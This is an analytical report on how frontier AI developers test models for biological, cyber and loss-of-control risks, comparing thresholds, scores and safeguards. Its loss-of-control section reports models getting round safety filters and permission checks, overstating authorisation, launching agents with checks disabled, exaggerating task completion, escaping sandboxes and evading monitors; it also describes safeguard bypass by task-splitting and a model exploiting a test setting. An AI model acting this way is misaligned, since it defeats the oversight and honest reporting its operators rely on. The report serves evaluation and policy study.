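Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test for CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the benchmark of 0.80. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. The third test asks models to design DNA that would get past the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic's "low concern" level requires all ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test because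 it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

The Virology Capabilities Test that Anthropic uses appears to be the same one that OpenAI lists as virology troubleshooting, since both companies cite the same expert average of about 22%. Anthropic uses that average as its benchmark, while OpenAI uses 31%. Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with them counted as right. SecureBio excluded refusals when it tested a pre-release version, which scored 57.8%.

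### Biological design tasks

Troubleshooting questions are a poor test of whether a model could help an expert make something new, so for CB-2 and Critical, both companies use design tasks, in which a model predicts how a biological sequence will behave or proposes a better one. Most of the data are unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The tasks use safer stand-ins for dangerous organisms, such as AAVs, which are harmless viruses used to deliver gene therapies.

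In one task Anthropic uses, developed by Dyno Therapeutics, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score higher. Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic set two benchmarks, these participants' 75th percentile score and their best score. Over eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 exceeded the 75th percentile on both prediction and design, and one attempt beat the best human score on prediction.

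OpenAI used four design tasks, and GPT-6 Astra missed the threshold on all of them:

- On predicting which AAV variants would assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.
- On predicting how mutations affect a human protein, its best score was 0.40 against 0.60.
- On predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter cells with different mammals' receptors, its best score was 0.45 against 0.75.
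- On predicting how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve, its best score was 12.58 against 9.40, where lower is better.

OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. For all but the AAV task, it surveyed 14 outside experts and says choosing a threshold was difficult. The card gives no human scores for the four tasks, so readers can't tell how a competent scientist would score.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use an AAV task from Dyno. Claude passed and GPT failed, but these results don't show which model is better because the companies used different conditions and thresholds. Anthropic's benchmark only required the model to beat a basic application of ESM-2, an open protein model, without any labelled examples. OpenAI gave its model 5,000 labelled examples and set a threshold about twice as high as ESM-2's score of 0.288.

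OpenAI also retired two older design tests because both were flawed. In one, some interim versions of the model used the name of a setting in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct. In the other, the answer key came from another AI model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that the tested model had learned to copy the other model's mistakes.

OpenAI has since added more tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model must predict whether each experiment supports a hypothesis. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. OpenAI calls these tests exploratory. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) separates informational assessments from the evaluations that the company uses to judge whether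 a model reaches High or Critical.

### How the results led to safeguards

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may have reached CB-1 and treated it as if it had. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, even though the model exceeded the lower of the two benchmarks on the RNA task and the only benchmark on the AAV task. Anthropic considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient, so it also gave weight to the weaknesses that red-teamers found. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported the literature, and gave precise estimates without good grounds. There is no pass mark for any of these weaknesses, so Anthropic's staff have to judge when a model has overcome them.

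This verdict is uncertain. Most of the red-teaming used a helpful-only version, and Anthropic says its confidence is modestly reduced because it suspects the weaknesses are worse in that version than in the one it released. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had already called the CB-2 decision "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the company's policy changes, so verdicts from before and after the update may not be comparable.

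A CB-1 rating comes with protections, including classifiers that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic also restricted Mythos 5.1's help with dual-use biology research, which has both legitimate and harmful applications, even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2. It gave the weaker Claude Opus 5 the same rating without the extra restrictions.

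The general public gets Fable, while vetted life scientists can apply for Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Strict filters also block legitimate work. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

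OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High as a precaution and kept the matching safeguards, as it had done with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra led to a change before release. SecureBio found that an early version with the system-level filters turned off rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so users would probably have been blocked anyway, but by only one of the two layers of protection.

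Misuse by trained people is also a practical concern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. A developer that tested only whether its model helps novices would not have covered such users.

### Four kinds of weapon, unequal treatment

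Developers focus on biology partly because of the possible scale of harm. OpenAI says biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones. Biology is also easier to test, because developers can compare models with practising scientists, use harmless viruses as stand-ins, and check predictions against laboratory results. A model's advice may also matter more in biology if OpenAI is right that a lack of laboratory know-how is a main obstacle for novices.

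OpenAI uses its biology results as an indicator for chemical weapons. Its GPT-6 Astra card lists ten biology tests, including two that OpenAI is retiring, and no chemistry tests. The safeguards for the combined biological and chemical category may work against chemical misuse, but the published scores don't measure the model's knowledge of chemistry. Anthropic includes chemical weapons in its thresholds and asked chemistry experts to rate Mythos 5.1, but all its automated weapons tests are about biology.

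OpenAI points out that much of the knowledge needed to develop nuclear weapons is classified, and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". This argument is fair, because a company without access to classified information can't easily check a model's answers, and a model's advice can't supply fissile material. It is a reason to test less, but not to publish no results at all. The argument is also weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so don't require a working bomb design. OpenAI discusses both types of weapon together and promises further work on them.

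Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 don't cover radiological or nuclear weapons, and the Mythos 5.1 card reports no weapons test for either. Each of Google's two levels covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records evaluations of all four capabilities in the entry that matches Google DeepMind's framework. A private company therefore seems able to do some testing of all four, although it may examine some much more thoroughly than others, and a single verdict may not show this.

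| Risk | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind, 2025 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Tested against a threshold, through expert red-teaming only | Described only; the rating relies on biology tests | Tested against a shared CBRN threshold |
| Biological | Tested against a threshold | Tested against a threshold | Tested against a shared CBRN threshold |
| Radiological | Described only, as part of CBRN in the compliance framework | Described only | Tested against a shared CBRN threshold |
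| Nuclear | Described only, as part of CBRN in the compliance framework | Described only | Tested against a shared CBRN threshold |

The Google DeepMind column is based on the Future of Life Institute's account, which reports that the evaluations covered each kind of weapon but does not give the models' scores for each.

### Results that regulators can't compare

Even in biology, where developers publish the most, regulators have trouble comparing the results. In October 2026, Sudarshan and colleagues concluded in GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. They also found that evaluations focus on the standard public version of a model and less consistently cover trusted-access programmes, which place fewer restrictions on vetted users. The AI Office has limited insight into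 how developers monitor and respond to new biological risks before and after release.

The report makes nine recommendations, five of which GovAI treats as priorities. One is to report biological uplift in a standard format. For the Virology Capabilities Test, the format would need to specify how to count refusals and which experts to use as the baseline. Another is to link each capability threshold to a named response. Anthropic's extra restrictions on Mythos 5.1, for example, were a sensible precaution, but because Anthropic introduced them below CB-2, outsiders can't tell what further steps reaching CB-2 would trigger.

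GovAI also wants developers to evaluate trusted-access versions. OpenAI has done some of this for GPT-Rosalind-6, its life-science model. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published eleven days after GovAI's report, includes the four design tasks from the GPT-6 Astra card and several troubleshooting tests.

The remaining priorities are to report how well safeguards resist biological misuse and to set up post-release monitoring, escalation and incident reporting. Comparing safeguards may be harder than comparing capabilities. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they should be strengthened as models improve.

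Some of the recommendations would require new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The Office has also hired a consortium to monitor CBRN risks from AI, as SecureBio (2026) announced in February. The consortium includes GovAI, and SecureBio is developing the biological evaluations. If the Office ran the same tests on every developer's models, it would no longer have to reconcile the companies' different baselines and ways of counting refusals.

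## How is cyber offence tested, and what happens when models outgrow the tests?

Cyber offence tests are easier to score than biology tests. A computer can check whether a model has taken control of a program, and developers can share public tests instead of each recruiting its own panel of experts. But models have improved so quickly that developers can no longer use several of these tests to show that a leading model is below a threshold.

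The Code's phrase "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" covers several skills. OpenAI lists four ways a model might contribute: automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. An operation combines many such steps to reach a goal inside a target's network, and scaling means running operations against many targets. Developers now test the first two skills routinely and the third in simulations, but they mostly don't test scaling.

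### Where developers draw the line

All members of the industry's main safety body have frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum adds that setting and evaluating thresholds for this risk can be challenging. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have set theirs as follows:

| Developer | Level | What the model can do |
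|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tier 1 | Gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques, but needs human input to complete large-scale operations |
| Anthropic | Tier 2 | Conducts whole operations on its own, develops novel offensive capabilities and adapts to keep its foothold |
| OpenAI | Tier 1 | Matches public resources, or gives material help with known methods |
| OpenAI | Tier 2 | Removes bottlenecks that stop small organisations from scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |
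| OpenAI | Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Google | Uplift level 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |

None of these definitions contains a number, whereas METR's sample framework used the number of hours a human expert would need. The levels also differ between developers. A model that could run complete attacks on its own, using only known techniques, would fit OpenAI's tier 2 but fall between Anthropic's tiers, because it would be too autonomous for Tier 1 and not inventive enough for Tier 2. Google has only one cyber level, and in April 2026 it added a lower "tracked" level for CBRN but not for cyber.

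### From puzzles to simulated networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, a format from hacking competitions. The tester hides a piece of data, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and the model passes by retrieving it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which compares about fifteen cyber benchmarks, describes several tests of this kind. Cybench has 40 tasks from four competitions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has its own set at four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". These puzzles show whether a model has hacking skills, but each one is designed to have a solution, and an attacker facing real software can't be sure there is one.

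Other tests use flaws that people have already found in real software. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of one of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities and must write code that makes the program crash. A crash confirms the flaw but doesn't show that an attacker could do anything useful with it. Another test, CVE-Bench, uses web applications. OpenAI runs 34 of them and gives the model neither the source code nor a description of the flaw.

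Exploit tests measure how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into control of the program. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each of 16 steps. ExploitGym has almost 900 flaws from open-source programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. In a test that Anthropic built from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, the model has to find a flaw in fully patched software without any clues and then exploit it. The score depends on how much control the model gains.

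Anthropic developed another test with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The model receives crashes that an older Claude model found in Firefox 147 and has to turn one into a working exploit. The test omits the browser's process sandbox, which helps contain attacks, so a perfect score wouldn't mean the model could take over a Firefox user's computer.

Cyber ranges come closest to the Code's wording. A range is a simulated network of several machines with a chain of weaknesses, which the model must work through to reach a goal such as taking over the whole network. AISI has two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and OpenAI has 15 of its own. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, is similar, and several developers report results on it.

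Even these ranges leave out much of what determines harm. The descriptions Epoch AI collected don't mention a security team that notices the intruder and responds. A range also can't show how many organisations an attacker could hit at once. Most tests treat every target as equally valuable, so breaking an obscure program scores the same as breaking one that hospitals depend on. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench is an exception. It uses 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and the main score is the amount of simulated money the model steals.

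### The latest scores

For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off. It compared the model with its predecessor, Mythos 5, and with the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 attempts | 98.0% | 88.4% | 52.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: attempts that reached the top grade | 17 | 13 | 4 |
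| OSS-Fuzz: attempts that found any flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws and differ almost entirely in how well they exploit them. A test that counted only discoveries would not have shown this difference. Anthropic says it didn't train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and that the model's skill probably reflects general progress. If so, a developer can't keep a model out of this category just by leaving cyber tasks out of its training.

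On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.8 of the 16 steps. The average rose to 12.6 when the software running the test told the model to keep trying after it stopped early. Across both versions of the test, the model produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. It also beat Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, though that result is a little less reliable because the model under test also judges whether its exploit used the intended flaw.

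Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test. Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 flaws and Opus 5.5 about 340, so the test may soon stop distinguishing the strongest models.

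Simulated operations are still harder. On CyScenarioBench, Epoch AI gives Mythos 5 a score of 36.7%. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, scored 29.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, both older than Mythos 5, scored zero.

### When a test stops ruling anything out

A rule-out test is saturated once a model solves nearly every task in it. The developer can't use that result to show that the model is below a threshold, but can still use the test to show this for a weaker model that scores badly.

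Models saturated the Firefox test within a few generations. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. By September, Mythos 5.1 failed only five times in 250. Anthropic has already dropped CyberGym from its system cards for the same reason.

A test can also saturate well below 100% if some of its tasks are impossible. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw. ExploitGym estimates that a full exploit is possible for only 60–70% of its flaws, even with standard protections turned off. A model that scored 60% on ExploitGym might therefore have little left to solve.

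Saturation made comparisons between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misleading. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests available at the time, so they looked about equally capable. Some evaluators had also tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined the benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into one index. On that index, the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The estimate for Mythos Preview is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

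When models score near the maximum on existing tests, developers respond partly by finding harder ones. ExploitGym is a follow-on to CyberGym, and ExploitBench gives partial credit, which shows progress that a pass-or-fail score would hide. But each new test may be hard enough for only the next few models.

Developers also rely on outside testing. AISI's cyber ranges helped distinguish the leading models in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower range in three of ten attempts and no other model completed it. AISI also ran range tests on Opus 5 before its release. These tests let readers check a developer's own results, and AISI can run the same range on several companies' models.

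More realistic tests need better containment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

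### Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said it was getting closer to Tier 2 and completing more and more tasks autonomously. It kept the model in the lower tier mainly because it had "yet to see novel offensive capability". That judgement depends on what counts as novel. Mythos models have found many previously unknown flaws, but a new flaw can belong to a familiar type. Mozilla, for instance, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, although the model didn't find any entirely new classes of vulnerability.

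The published tests are also a poor match for the threshold. Tier 2 is about conducting whole operations, but the four capability tests in the Mythos 5.1 card all involve finding or exploiting flaws in individual programs, and the card has no cyber range result. The card for Opus 5, a weaker model, had two kinds of evidence about operations, CyScenarioBench and AISI's ranges. Anthropic may have had similar evidence for Mythos 5.1, but readers can't tell from the card how well the model would conduct a whole operation.

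The same model would probably be in tier 2, the middle tier of OpenAI's system, because automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" is enough to qualify. A regulator who compared only the tier numbers could conclude that Mythos 5.1 was less dangerous than an OpenAI model with similar abilities.

Cyber offence still counts as tested against a threshold, since Anthropic set the tiers, published results and gave a verdict. But Anthropic hasn't said what score would move a model up a tier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's biology evaluations, asking what higher number would have triggered the next threshold.

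### Same model, different access

Mythos 5.1 stayed in Tier 1, but Anthropic decided its scores justified extra safeguards. As with biology, these safeguards apply to Fable, the public version, which blocks potentially harmful cyber work. Organisations can now apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program.

The blocking works in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic found that the blocks took effect consistently across its cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. It concluded that the public version gave no uplift over that older model.

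This conclusion holds only if attackers can't get round the blocks. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying and didn't get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for the critical steps. This kind of misuse is hard to prevent because Anthropic's policy allows each request on its own. Another tester, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two of them.

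Developers and governments have no agreed way to rate how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic has proposed four criteria: how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By these criteria, Anthropic hasn't found a critical bypass for Fable 5.1.

The safeguards also hinder people defending systems. Anthropic lets the public use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. It accepted that the blocks would stop some legitimate work. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust.

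Under its governance framework, OpenAI adapts safeguards to a model's capability and how it releases the model, rather than attaching particular safeguards to each cyber tier. It won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. After release, it relies on automated detection, human review and investigations. Epoch AI's comparison also includes a separate cyber version of GPT-5.5.

If a model reaches Google's alert threshold for cyber, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. For a model at the critical level, the safeguards may include user verification, monitoring and moderation of accounts. Google then prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal governance body must approve before release.

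When Google judges that remaining risk, it can consider what other public models already do. If a competitor's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That is sensible for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Comparing against other public models also means that the release decision can use a different baseline from the threshold, which compares the model with a world without generative AI.

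### Do high scores mean more attacks?

Developers can measure cyber skills well because they can test models on the same software that people use, whereas tests involving pathogens need a harmless stand-in. They can also repeat an attempt hundreds of times. In ExploitBench, a program checks each step and reruns the exploit under changed conditions, so a model can't pass by copying a memorised answer. These checks make the scores a good guide to whether a model can exploit a particular kind of flaw.

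Evidence from outside the tests is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May, just after Mythos Preview became available. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

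Results from curl, a heavily audited code library, support this explanation. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, of low severity, along with four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than earlier tools. Mythos 5.2 may be a bigger step, since a Mozilla engineer quoted by Pogorelec says it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results on Firefox. However, these figures all come from defenders, and attacks become harder when defenders find and fix flaws.

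Data on actual misuse are more directly relevant to the Code's category. Anthropic analysed malicious use of AI and found that attackers were using it in later, more complex stages of their operations, and that attacks were becoming more autonomous. This fits the trend in the scores, but doesn't show that doubling a model's score would double the damage it causes. The most common uses were still preparations for an attack, such as writing malware, which none of the four capability tests in the Mythos 5.1 card measures.

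## How do developers test for loss of control?

Developers test for loss of control indirectly, by measuring things that could lead to it. The Code describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In a cyber test, someone can tell the model to attack and see how far it gets, but no developer can stage a loss of control and count how often it happens. Instead, developers test whether a model can automate AI research, because AI systems that build their own successors could improve faster than people can check them. They also look at how the model behaves in simulated situations where it could deceive people or exceed its instructions, and whether anyone would notice if it did either.

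### Where the thresholds are

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combine these abilities in different ways:

| Developer | Level | When a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tier 1 | It reliably completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| OpenAI | Tier 2 | It has about the same impact as an expert on complex, sustained tasks, and can reliably evade detection |
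| OpenAI | Tier 3 | It outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out evasion of human control |
| Google | Stealth and situational awareness (tracked level) | It understands its setting and can get round basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control |
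| Google | Research acceleration level 1 | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google | Research automation level 1 | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |
| Anthropic | Threat model 1: misalignment | People rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to act autonomously and conceal its actions |
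| Anthropic | Threat model 2: automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or it dramatically accelerates AI progress |

Each of OpenAI's tiers covers both how skilled a model is and how well it avoids detection. On a plain reading, a model that matched experts on long projects but couldn't reliably avoid detection would not have reached tier 2. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

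Google treats stealth and research ability separately. If a model reaches the stealth level, Google periodically assesses the remaining misalignment risk and can add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. These assessments include high-risk uses inside the company, where a misaligned model could do damage before release. OpenAI's framework also covers internal use in some cases.

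Anthropic's first threat model depends partly on how people use the AI model, so a company could bring a model within its scope just by giving that model more access.

A model could meet one developer's research threshold but not another's, even though the thresholds look similar. For example, a model that could do all of a company's AI research at three times the cost of its staff would meet Anthropic's threshold, but probably not Google's.

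### Can a model replace AI researchers?

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached its research threshold, mainly because the model didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones, when its own staff used it every day. The model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored important instructions. This evidence is more realistic than a benchmark, but outsiders can't reproduce it.

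Anthropic no longer runs many of its older automated tests of AI research because recent models have beaten the best human scores on them. A newer internal test, CoBench, gives the model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date. The model must find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model capable of replacing its research staff would score at least 85%, so the test can rule out that capability but not confirm it. Mythos 5.1 scored below that threshold, slightly below Opus 5 and above Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff still found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work, which suggests that CoBench doesn't measure everything that makes a model useful.

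To test for acceleration, the other half of the threshold, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it can attribute to AI. One indicator is an index that combines many benchmarks, which places Mythos 5.1 roughly on the trend that began with Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and Opus 5 scored 160.7, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the index can't show which model is better. Anthropic also tracks acceleration directly, but it has withheld many of these measures from the public and says they would be slow to show a very recent change.

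As an outside check, METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, along with 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. The model did very well on a task with a clear numerical goal, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models for similar tasks. On open-ended research and conceptual reasoning, Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up researchers. METR did not try to verify whether the model complied with Anthropic's threshold.

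Making researchers faster speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor, because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, they estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. METR suspects that the staff's estimates were too high.

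By November 2026, the estimates were close enough to the research threshold that Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. He cited a METR report that estimated AI research inside Anthropic had accelerated by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. If METR's figure measures the same thing as Anthropic's threshold, the top of that range is well above the threshold of two. Applying the caution that Anthropic uses for its lower biology threshold would then have put Mythos 5.2 over the research threshold.

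Google also uses its own rate of progress as evidence. In most risk areas, an attacker might work harder than the developer's testers to bring out a model's abilities. But Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own researchers' results with a model are a reasonable guide to what others could achieve. OpenAI has given GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for AI self-improvement, EconoTimes reported.

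### How does the model behave, and would anyone notice?

Anthropic runs an automated behavioural audit to find out what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do. AI systems put the model through simulated situations and score its conduct. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. It was more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to believe users who claimed an authorisation it couldn't check. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task.

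Anthropic also monitors how its staff use the model. It found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety filter or a faulty permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few others, the model started additional agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The monitoring found no overtly malicious acts or long-running deception.

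Developers can learn more about loss of control from these results than from a research benchmark. But Anthropic sets no pass mark for them and instead compares each model with earlier ones, so the audit counts as testing without a threshold. If each new model only has to behave about as well as the last, small declines could add up over several releases.

Anthropic tests whether misbehaviour would go unnoticed by giving the model a hidden side task in a simulated workplace while a monitor watches. Recent models evaded monitoring more often than earlier ones on some of Anthropic's tests and in trials by AISI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It reports that Mythos 5.2 escaped AISI's weakest simulated sandbox unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in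 about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

It isn't clear how such a figure relates to the thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's tier 2 only if it evades detection "reliably", but the framework doesn't specify how often that is. The figure also depends as much on the monitor as on the model. A developer could lower it by using a better monitor, which would improve safety but wouldn't make the model less capable of stealth.

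### Why Anthropic relies on a written argument

Anthropic accepts that its first threat model already applies to Mythos 5.1 and some earlier models, so it can't use a low capability score to rule out the risk. It has to show that a model with these capabilities and this much access is still unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That argument depends on the model's behaviour, the safeguards around it, and the chance that testers have missed something.

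A good behaviour score also wouldn't rule out loss of control, because a better-behaved model can still pose more risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights that Anthropic called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but people give it ten times as many sensitive tasks. There would be five times as many dangerous incidents, and a more capable model could do more damage in each.

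Anthropic makes its case in a written argument. It published one for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its August Risk Report contains a version built on eight claims, which Anthropic supports with tests, monitoring data and reasoning:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic hasn't noticed, is very unlikely.
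4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed, and that appears only in certain contexts, is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that depends on context.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed misalignment that affects a model everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
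8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

The claims differ in strength. If a model were misaligned everywhere and Anthropic hadn't noticed, the safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the third claim, that such a model is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. These four lines of evidence aren't fully independent. If models behaved well whenever they suspected a test, both the current tests and Anthropic's experience of earlier models could be misleading.

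For each new model, Anthropic checks whether any claim has become weaker. It kept the first claim for Mythos 5.1 despite the model's better results in stealth tests, partly because it had moved its main monitoring system to a stronger model. It also noted that the evidence about Mythos 5.1's alignment was somewhat weaker, because it had less experience using the model internally than it had with Mythos 5 at the time of the August report. A score alone would not have reflected either consideration. However, the developer writes and judges the argument itself, and no particular result would force it to change its conclusion.

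Outside reviewers can help with this problem if they have enough access and independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and its comments didn't change the reviewers' conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms for future reviews.

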